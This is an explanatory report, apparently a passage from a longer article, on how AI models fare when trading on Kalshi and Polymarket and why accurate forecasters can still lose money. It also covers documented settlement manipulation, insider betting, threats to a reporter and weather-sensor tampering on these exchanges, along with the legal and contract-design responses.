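| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5 percent | −1.8 percent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8 percent | no trades |

The models chose their own markets on Polymarket and traded far less there, which may explain much of the difference. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, made 86 trades on Polymarket and 886 on Kalshi. On Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list, and between 71 and 97 percent of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather. They also closed most positions early, so they paid the spread a second time.

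Grok 4.20 was 15.5 percent ahead on 6 February. Five days later it lost 9 percent of its account in a few hours, when several related bets went wrong together. Limiting the amount at risk in each market gives little protection against simultaneous losses like these.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the models' probabilities were better than the prices, so these losses don't show that accurate forecasters lose money. The Prophet Arena leaderboard is more relevant. Gu and colleagues report that every AI agent on it lost money, although several had beaten the market under standard scoring rules.

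*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study, *The Losing Winner*, in which training improved a program's accuracy but worsened its returns. The most accurate version lost 14.8 percent. Accuracy there meant how often the program picked the right side, which is a poor guide to profit. Someone who always backs the favourite is right most of the time but still loses money after fees if the prices are fair.

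A weak model can also lose money simply by trading a lot. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the price history of four Kalshi events to test a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and a program that traded at random. The model lost $111 trading 2,077 contracts and the random trader lost $5 trading 83, so each lost 5 or 6 cents per contract.

### An accurate forecaster who loses

Gu and colleagues show that even without fees or spreads, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can expect to lose. Their example has three possible outcomes, which could be three candidates in an election. The last two columns compare a $100 bet sized by the Kelly criterion with a bet in proportion to the gap between forecast and price:

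| Candidate | Price | Forecast | True chance | Kelly bet | Proportional bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.10 | buy 80 contracts | sell 32 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | buy 320 | buy 44 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.80 | buy 40 | sell 12 |
| Average profit | | | | −$28 | +$14 |

Both the forecaster and the market are badly wrong about C. The forecaster has a slightly better Brier score overall, mainly because she sees that A is overpriced. If she uses the Kelly criterion to bet on all three outcomes, she spends $64 on A, $32 on B and $4 on C, and gets back only $72 on average.

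One contract on each candidate costs $1 in total and always pays $1, so subtracting 100 such sets from the Kelly bet doesn't change its profit. That leaves selling 20 contracts on A, buying 220 on B and selling 60 on C. The Kelly bet depends on the ratios between probabilities, and cutting C from 0.10 to 0.04 is a bigger relative change than cutting A from 0.80 to 0.64. It therefore sells three times as many contracts on C, where she is wrong, as on A, where she is right. The proportional bet sells more contracts on A than on C.

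Gu and colleagues blame the Kelly criterion's assumption that the forecast is the true probability. The scoring rule matters too. Under the logarithmic rule, this forecaster does worse than the market, averaging −2.73 against −2.09. Before costs, a Kelly bettor's capital grows in the long run only if she beats the market under the logarithmic rule, so a better Brier score than the market's doesn't guarantee growth.

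### The proper bet

Gu and colleagues looked for a way of sizing bets that makes money on average whenever the forecaster is more accurate than the price. They call it proper betting, and each proper scoring rule has its own version. In their notation, p is the forecast and q is the market price. For a yes-or-no event under Brier's rule, the bettor takes a position of

2(p − q)

contracts, buying if her forecast is above the price and selling if it is below. Write t for the true chance. If the price doesn't move while she trades, her average profit is 2(p − q)(t − q), and multiplying out the squares confirms that

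2(p − q)(t − q) = [(q − t)² − (p − t)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the score gap, or how much lower her expected Brier penalty is than the market's. The last part, the divergence, measures how far her forecast is from the price and is never negative. In practice her own trades push the price against her, and the extra cost is the liquidity loss. This gives

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

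A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore makes money on average, before fees, as long as the liquidity loss is no greater than the divergence. The formula also explains how an inaccurate forecaster can profit, as in the second row below, which is another of Gu and colleagues' examples:

| Forecast | Price | True chance | Score gap | Divergence | Profit before liquidity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
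| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.04 | +0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.08 | 0.16 | +0.08 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The forecaster who says 0.90 profits because she is on the right side of the price, as was the bettor who beat a bookmaker despite having a worse forecast.

Under Hanson's market scoring rule with Brier's score, the bettor buys her 2(p − q) contracts at an average price halfway between q and p. Her liquidity loss, which is the money she loses because her own trades move the price, is therefore (p − q)². This cancels the divergence, so her profit is only the score gap. On an exchange with many standing offers near the current price, her trades move the price less, and she can keep some of the divergence as well.

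A forecaster who beats the market price on a single yes-or-no event is always on the right side of it, so the size of her bet doesn't affect whether she makes money on average. Size matters when there are more than two outcomes or many events. Suppose six events are all priced at 0.50. She gives one of them a 0.90 chance, which is correct, and gives each of the other five 0.52, when their true chance is 0.40. Her average Brier penalty is still lower than the market's. If she buys one contract on each event, she makes an average of 40 cents on the first and loses an average of 10 cents on each of the others, so she loses 10 cents overall. With the proper bet, she buys 0.8 contracts on the first event and 0.04 on each of the others, and makes an average of 30 cents overall.

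Gu and colleagues also proved that this is essentially the only way to size bets that keeps the guarantee. Any rule that differs from it more than trivially will lose money in some case where the forecaster is more accurate than the market. The profit formula also holds for actual results if the outcome replaces the true chance, so anyone who bet this way and scored better than the market over a series of events must have made money before fees and liquidity losses. But a forecaster can't be sure beforehand that she will score better, and the rule neither maximises her profit nor limits her risk.

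### Testing the rule

Gu and colleagues applied several betting rules to their archive of AI forecasts. For the five versions that were more accurate than the market, their figures imply these returns:

| Model | Proper bet | Equal bet on every market | One equal bet per question, on the largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +38.9 percent | +8.6 percent | +8.8 percent |
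| Claude Fable 5 | +29.0 percent | +2.2 percent | −19.3 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt A) | +27.9 percent | +2.0 percent | −8.7 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +26.7 percent | +4.3 percent | −13.2 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.9 percent | +5.8 percent | −32.9 percent |

With Kelly betting, four of the five models lost all their money, while the fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, multiplied its money more than twelvefold. The test's version of Kelly betting allowed borrowing to place bets, which the standard Kelly criterion never requires, so the test may make Kelly betting look worse than it is.

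One version of GPT-5.5 returned 16.8 percent with the proper bet even though it was less accurate than the market. The score gap lowered its return by 15.4 points, and the divergence raised it by 32.2. The remaining 12 versions returned between −6.8 and +7.3 percent, and most of these returns were too close to zero to rule out luck.

These simulations assume that the bets don't move the price, so they leave out the liquidity loss. This is generous because most of the simulated profit came from the divergence. For the best version of Gemini, the divergence contributed 27.2 of the 38.9 points. Under a market scoring rule, liquidity losses would have cancelled that contribution, leaving only about 11.7 points.

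A small live test did include these costs. In April and May 2026, Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days with $200. It updated its forecasts and adjusted its positions every two hours, so it could profit from price movements without waiting for the result. It finished with $360.67, a gain of 80 percent after $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2 percent.

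This shows that the method can work with real spreads and fees, but it is weak evidence that the method would keep working. One model traded in 129 markets for less than a month, and a few trades produced much of the profit. Gu and colleagues also dropped a market on the month's top AI model, because its rules didn't specify which ranking would decide it. With so few trades, a choice like this can change the result. Kagan works for Kalshi's research group, and the exchange has an interest in showing that skilled forecasters can profit there. The result also may not hold for larger sums, since $200 barely moves a price.

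One of the live trades shows how an AI forecaster can gain an advantage from the timing of an official measurement. Traders were betting on whether the US oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, so traders expected the level to fall. But the official weekly figure records the stock at 7 a.m. on Friday, before the first shipments could count. Based on this, the model bought 81 contracts at 12 cents each and sold them the next day at 87 cents, for a profit of $60.75.

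A bad forecaster can lose more money by betting more when it disagrees more with the market. Wang and colleagues replayed 58 past Polymarket bets by an AI agent whose Brier penalty was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always forecasting 50 percent. With equal stakes, the agent lost 10.7 percent. With stakes proportional to the disagreement, it lost 55.5 percent, because its most confident bets were often wrong. This rule also differed from the proper bet because it scaled the dollars staked instead of the number of contracts, so it bought far more of the cheap contracts.

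A stricter system that rejected doubtful trades and staked at most a quarter of the Kelly amount made 15.9 percent with the same forecasts. It kept only 42 trades, some of which had not yet settled, so the result is promising but weak evidence.

### Betting against an AI's own forecasts

An outsider can also look for contradictions in an AI's forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures these contradictions by the largest profit a bettor could be sure of making if each forecast were the opening price of a market with a logarithmic scoring rule and b = $1.

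Suppose a model gives an event the probability a and gives its opposite the probability c. If the two don't add up to 1, the bettor moves the first price to x and the second to 1 − x. Her profit is

- 2 ln x − ln(a(1 − c)) if the event happens
- 2 ln(1 − x) − ln((1 − a)c) if it does not.

She chooses x to make the two profits equal, which guarantees her

−2 ln(√(a(1 − c)) + √((1 − a)c)).

For forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60, she moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and makes one cent whatever happens. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.10 away from 1, but those forecasts guarantee her almost six cents because the logarithmic rule penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Paleka and colleagues counted a set of forecasts as inconsistent if it allowed a sure profit of at least one cent.

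The researchers ran ten kinds of consistency check on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. One check compared the forecast for "A and B" with the forecasts for A and for B if A happens. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the arbitrage on one kind of check, the forecasts didn't become more accurate, or more consistent on the checks left out of the adjustment.

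Models have become much more accurate since 2024, but that doesn't show how consistent they are now. Alur and colleagues found in 2025 that a single model's forecasts for the same question varied from one run to the next. If an operator traded at each new forecast, an outsider could request forecasts repeatedly, buy when the forecast was low and sell when it was high. Averaging several runs reduces this problem and improves accuracy. On one set of questions, averaging ten forecasts cut the Brier penalty from 0.118 to 0.114.

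Models can also find contradictions in market prices. In the archive that Gu and colleagues studied, Gemini 3 found that traders had priced more than three inches of January rain in Dallas as more likely than more than two inches. It gave the two-inch contract a 22 percent chance when the market price was 98 cents, and the outcome favored its forecast over the market's.

### When AI traders make the same mistakes

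A market is usually more accurate than its average trader because different people's errors partly cancel. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same errors, so adding more of them helps much less. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model trade on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. They estimate how many independent forecasters N traders are worth with the formula

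N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and so are a thousand. The ten-copy market chose the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one copy on its own, a difference that chance could explain.

Models from different companies had a lower correlation of 0.40, which makes ten traders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Much of the similarity seems to come from preference training, which teaches models to give answers that raters prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 68 to 78 percent. The questions were about common misconceptions, so shared errors may be less frequent in forecasts of news events.

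If similar AI traders supplied most of the money in a market, the price would probably move towards their shared forecast, including its mistakes. Another copy of the same model would then have no reason to bet, because its forecast would match the price. A person or a different model that didn't share the mistake could profit from it, but correcting the price would take enough money to trade against all the copies at once.

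## Recorded cases of insiders and of bettors who influenced the result

The AI models that traded on Kalshi and Polymarket could win only by forecasting and betting well. Some people on the same exchanges had an easier way to win because they could influence the result or already knew it. The most detailed evidence of influence comes from a bet on the price of Bitcoin, which anyone with enough money can move for a few seconds.

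### A bet that settles every five minutes

In February 2026 Polymarket launched contracts that pay $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new one starts every five minutes. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied 16,073 of these periods up to early April.

The price that settles the contract combines trades from many exchanges, but it stays very close to the price on Binance, the largest. Bitcoin typically moves only about 0.07 percent in five minutes. A burst of buying or selling on Binance in the last few seconds can therefore decide the bet.

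Suppose a bettor pays $1,000 for 10,000 "down" contracts at 10 cents each. Just before the close, she sells $1 million of Bitcoin to push the price below its starting level, then buys it back afterwards. If these trades lose her 0.03 percent, or $300, she has spent $1,300 for a chance to collect $10,000. The plan makes money on average if the push works more than 13 percent of the time, even if she has no opinion about where Bitcoin is heading.

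Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance after Polymarket began offering these short contracts with trading in a 100-day period before. After the launch, the gap between purchases and sales rose by about 50 percent in a contract's last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the contract's period. The jump was about 3.9 times as large when the bet was still close to even ten seconds before the end. In those close cases, about a quarter of the last-second price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas real news about Bitcoin would have had a more lasting effect. There was no such reversal before the launch.

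To find the periods most likely to contain a push, they divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second amount earlier in the same period. They classed the top tenth as manipulated, which gave 1,613 periods with a ratio of at least 16. The measure does not use the contract's price or who won. These periods fall more often on weekends and overnight, when trading is thin and the same amount of money moves Bitcoin's price further.

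In these periods, pushes against the favourite often succeeded:

| Favourite's chance, by the market price ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins in normal periods | Underdog wins after a push in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 percent | 41 percent | 65 percent |
| 60–70 percent | 29 percent | 68 percent |
| 70–80 percent | 18 percent | 54 percent |
| 80–90 percent | 9 percent | 54 percent |
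| 90–100 percent | 1 percent | 34 percent |

Part of this difference would appear even without manipulation, because heavy selling lowers a price whatever the seller's reason, and the last column includes only periods when heavy late trading favoured the underdog. The table shows that late trades often decide the bet. The evidence that traders intended this comes from the timing, the reversals and what happened when Polymarket changed its rules.

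### Who won the money

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, under the address of a digital wallet instead of a name. Dai and colleagues label a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 from them in total. Of 243,155 wallets, 821 meet this test. Before fees, the results were:

| Group | Manipulated periods | All other periods |
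|---|---|---|
| 821 wallets labelled manipulators | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The label depends on profit, and the blockchain doesn't show who was trading on Binance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a wallet could qualify through luck or unrelated information. Wallets chosen for their winnings in some periods will always look good in those periods, but if they were only lucky, they should roughly break even in the others. The $8.2 million may therefore include the profits of some innocent winners, though it leaves out the profits of anyone who spread them across many small wallets.

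The late trades could have an innocent explanation. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, so she might buy Bitcoin as insurance and unintentionally push up the price. Dai and colleagues reject this explanation for two reasons. First, when one side already has a 90 percent chance, a small move in Bitcoin hardly changes the contract's value, so she has little to insure, yet pushes still overturned a third of these bets. Second, market makers build up their positions gradually, while the Bitcoin trades arrive in a burst at the end. The first reason seems stronger, since a market maker with something to insure might wait until the end to buy Bitcoin.

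Suspicion of manipulation also harms ordinary bettors, even when no push overturns their bets. In Dai and colleagues' model, Bitcoin dealers who see someone buy "up" contracts suspect that a late purchase of Bitcoin is a push, so they raise their price less. This makes "up" slightly less likely to win. A manipulator can offset this with her push, but an ordinary buyer pays the same price for a contract that is worth less. The Bitcoin price also becomes less informative. Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulators can improve accuracy doesn't easily apply here, because it concerns traders who distort a forecast, not traders who change the result.

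### What happened when the settlement price became an average

In August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price. From 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the first 79 days of the 60-second rule:

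| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in last-second order flow since before the launch | 30 percent | 13 percent |
| Underdog wins after a push, favourite at 90 percent or more | 27 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Underdog wins in normal periods, favourite at 90 percent or more | 0.7 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Profit of 921 wallets in manipulated periods | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The researchers chose the 921 wallets by applying their earlier test to the period before the change. The fall in these wallets' profit is limited evidence, because wallets that had won by luck would also have stopped winning, and only 323 were still trading. But the first two rows show the same change and don't depend on choosing winners. There was also little sign that manipulators had started spreading their pushes over the full minute. Together with the reversals, this evidence makes deliberate manipulation by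 far the most likely explanation.

A longer contract also seems to reduce manipulation. Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract originally settled the same way as the five-minute one, but last-second order flow rose by only about 7 percent when it closed. There was no detectable effect on the size of price moves, and no reversal followed. Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price in 15 minutes, so a push of a given size is less likely to decide the bet.

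### Bettors who already know

An insider can profit without influencing the event. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes six new Polymarket wallets that bought contracts on a US–Israeli strike on Iran hours before it happened in February 2026. They paid as little as 10 cents a contract and made about $1.2 million.

*Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), a report by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, looked for wallets like these among 12,355 that had placed "longshot" bets. A longshot was a bet of at least $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less, and the report examined 78,496 of them. The group calls a wallet an "Orca" if it bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75 percent of its longshots. It found 556 Orcas, 152 of them active in military markets. In a press release, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders,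 threatening operational security*, the group says those 152 won more than $8 million.

Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, reports that wallets classed as Orcas won 97.2 percent of their bets on average. This is weaker evidence of inside information than it seems, because a wallet has to win often to count as an Orca. Someone with no inside information who makes four separate bets, each with a 35 percent chance of winning, wins at least three of them about one time in eight.

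Other findings don't have this problem. The group's earlier research counted losing bets as well as winning ones, and found that more than half of all longshot bets on military markets won, although their prices implied a chance of at most 35 percent. A few surprising events could still explain much of that result, since everyone who bets on the same attack wins or loses together. More than half of the Orcas also placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account, as one would expect of people who joined to use a particular secret.

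Prosecutors have brought charges in a few cases. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes Gannon Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier accused of betting on the US raid against Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 prosecutors charged a Google employee with using inside information to make more than $1 million betting on what people were searching for. On Kalshi, bettors predicted the winner of the reality show *Survivor* very accurately. The show airs months after filming, so many people could have known the result.

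### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

The argument for allowing insiders to bet is that their bets bring their information into the price, and traders who copy them can speed this up. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that Orcas bet first in markets on major military events, and that high-volume traders and automated accounts followed. Landymore reports that two bettors copied one Orca's bet on US military action in Iran, staking $200,000 and $100,000 hours before the bombing began.

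An insider's bet can make a market's price more accurate, but in a market on a military operation it also leaks a secret. If traders can spot the bet within hours, so can the intelligence service of the country about to be attacked. The public gains little from a few hours' warning, while the soldiers involved could be killed.

Insiders also profit at the expense of people who thought the odds were fair. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, calls this "patently unfair". In the Glosten–Milgrom model, uninformed traders lose more as the share of informed traders grows, and might eventually leave. They hadn't left on a large scale by April 2026. Dai and colleagues cite figures showing that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion to about $24 billion in the seven months to April, despite widely reported scandals. Much of that trading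 has nothing to do with secrets, so people could be leaving the markets where insiders are most active even as the total rises.

Profits attract researchers to a market, but they are harder to justify when they go to insiders. A trader who spends weeks studying oil statistics produces a forecast that might not otherwise exist. An official who bets on his own office's decision usually knew the answer already, and the bet can give him a reason to change the decision. Nechepurenko found that documented insider cases nearly always concern deadlines, such as whether an attack will happen by a certain date. An official who has bet on a deadline may be able to win by hurrying or delaying the decision.

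### Candidates and campaign staff

Candidates and campaign staff can have inside information about an election and can also influence its result. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) describes the cases before that year's US midterms. In April Kalshi banned and fined a handful of candidates for betting on their own races. In May NPR reported that campaign staff had made thousands of dollars by using private polls to bet on their own candidates.

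A candidate who bets on himself mostly gains another reason to campaign, but one who bets against himself can profit by losing on purpose. Staff who use a private poll to place bets usually have much less influence over the result, but they are using information that belongs to the campaign. The economist Rajiv Sethi told NPR that prices in election betting markets can also be self-fulfilling. So someone could try to change a result by moving the price.

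Both exchanges now look for such bets. Kalshi checks its users against official lists of paid campaign staff, and said in July that it had blocked dozens of staffers from trading on elections. At least one staffer told NPR they had got around the block. Polymarket has 16 investigators, who receive hundreds of automatic alerts a day. A person familiar with the investigations said the company had referred at least two cases to the federal regulator.

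Sources disagree about how easily investigators can identify a bettor. Polymarket's head of investigations, Shana Bautista, says her team has always been able to identify potential suspects, even on the company's international exchange, where people can trade anonymously with cryptocurrency. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective often couldn't trace bettors past companies that pool many customers' money, and says that only authorities with legal powers can demand the customers' names. Both could be right, since Polymarket has data that outside researchers don't.

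### Threats to a reporter and a tampered thermometer

A bettor who can't change an event may still be able to change the record of it. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. Nobody was hurt, but people had wagered more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about the date of an Iranian strike on Israel, and missiles that Israel intercepted didn't count.

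Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) describes how strangers then asked Fabian to correct his report, and how someone circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree. Another journalist said an acquaintance had offered him a share of the winnings if he persuaded Fabian to change the story. One man, who claimed that he and others would lose $900,000, threatened Fabian's life and mentioned his family.

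In an interview for a *Washington Post* story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Fabian said the threats had frightened him enough to at least consider revising the report. He left it unchanged, went to the police and published an account of the threats. A less experienced reporter might have given in, and one who took the money would have had no reason to tell anyone.

A suspected case in France involved a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, which Polymarket used for bets on the daily temperature in Paris. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim's CNN report, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, describes two days in April 2026 when users won bets on unexpected jumps in temperature. France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint about tampering. Its technicians had first examined the data and inspected the station,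 according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual amount.

NPR (2026) reported that a trader deleted their Polymarket account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. People online guessed that someone had used a lighter or a hairdryer, but the police were still investigating. The evidence gives good reason to suspect tampering but doesn't establish who did it.

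### How common is this?

These cases don't show how often people cheat. Journalists hear about a threat when the victim speaks up, and about a faulty sensor when somebody notices an odd reading, but a successful bribe may leave no trace. On the other hand, nobody writes about the many markets that settle without trouble. Nechepurenko's inventory contains eight publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading, from a platform for which his data cover more than 900,000 markets.

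Dai and colleagues didn't measure how common manipulation is either. They classed a tenth of the Bitcoin periods as manipulated only because they chose to study the top tenth. Investigation counts don't give a reliable rate either. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first three months of 2026, but trading and attention to insiders had also grown.

Nechepurenko cites an estimate by Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir that suspicious traders on Polymarket made about $143 million over two years. Their method flags bets that were unusually large, well timed, concentrated on one side and profitable. The flagged bets won 69.9 percent of the time, far more often than in random reshufflings of the data. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole total, but some of the winners may have been skilled or quick to react to public news.

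Early price movement alone doesn't show that insiders traded, because good forecasters can also move a price before the news becomes public. Nechepurenko proposes measuring the share of a price's total movement that happened before the news. If a contract opened at 0.20, had reached 0.65 when the news broke and ended at 1, the share is 56 percent. In a pilot study of 725 markets, he used the time of settlement to estimate when the news came out, and the share didn't distinguish these markets from a comparison group.

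### What US law forbids

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction markets in the United States. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, imposes no general duty to reveal what one knows. Betting on a secret is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used confidential information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. A soldier who bets on a secret mission may well have breached such a duty, but a stranger who overheard him in a bar may not have owed one.

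Trying to influence the event, or spreading false statements to move the price, can also break the law. Exchanges' rules often prohibit more than the law does, so someone can lose an account for a bet that no prosecutor could pursue. US law requires that a contract be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", which seems hard to reconcile with the original five-minute Bitcoin bet.

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a way to judge whether certain contracts are in the public interest, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What's Allowed on Prediction Markets* (2026). *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue* (Marquez, 2026) describes fierce opposition from gambling and financial companies. A later proposal, covered in Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*, would confirm the agency's view that it alone, not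 the states, has authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture. NPR reported in October that the CFTC had done little to police the markets and left most of that work to the companies.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective wants Congress to ban markets on military events, government actions and elections, because an investigation takes months while a leak happens immediately. This seems right for military operations, since forecasts of them have little public value to outweigh the danger. The case is weaker for elections, where most bettors have no secrets and many people use the prices. A US ban would also be harder to enforce on an international exchange whose customers don't have to give their names.

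### Designing contracts that are harder to rig

Exchanges can prevent some manipulation without identifying anyone. Besides averaging the price and lengthening the contract, Dai and colleagues suggest choosing the closing moment at random, taxing late trades in the underlying asset, or limiting how many contracts each person can hold. In the earlier example, a limit of 1,000 contracts would reduce the bettor's possible payout to $1,000, while the push would still cost $300. The contracts would cost another $100, so she would need to succeed more than 40 percent of the time to profit, instead of 13 percent. The limit works only if she can't get around it by opening more accounts.

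The same approach could protect other sources. A temperature contract could use the median of several weather stations, so that heating one sensor could not raise the result above the highest reading at the others. A contract on a missile strike could require two independent reports. The requirement would make threatening one reporter less useful, but it could delay payment or leave the result in doubt when only one reporter was there.

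These changes don't stop people who already know the answer. To stop them, an exchange has to control who can trade. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*, reports that Kalshi has introduced employment checks for selected markets. Such a check can stop an employee from betting in her own name, but it won't catch a friend who places the bet for her.
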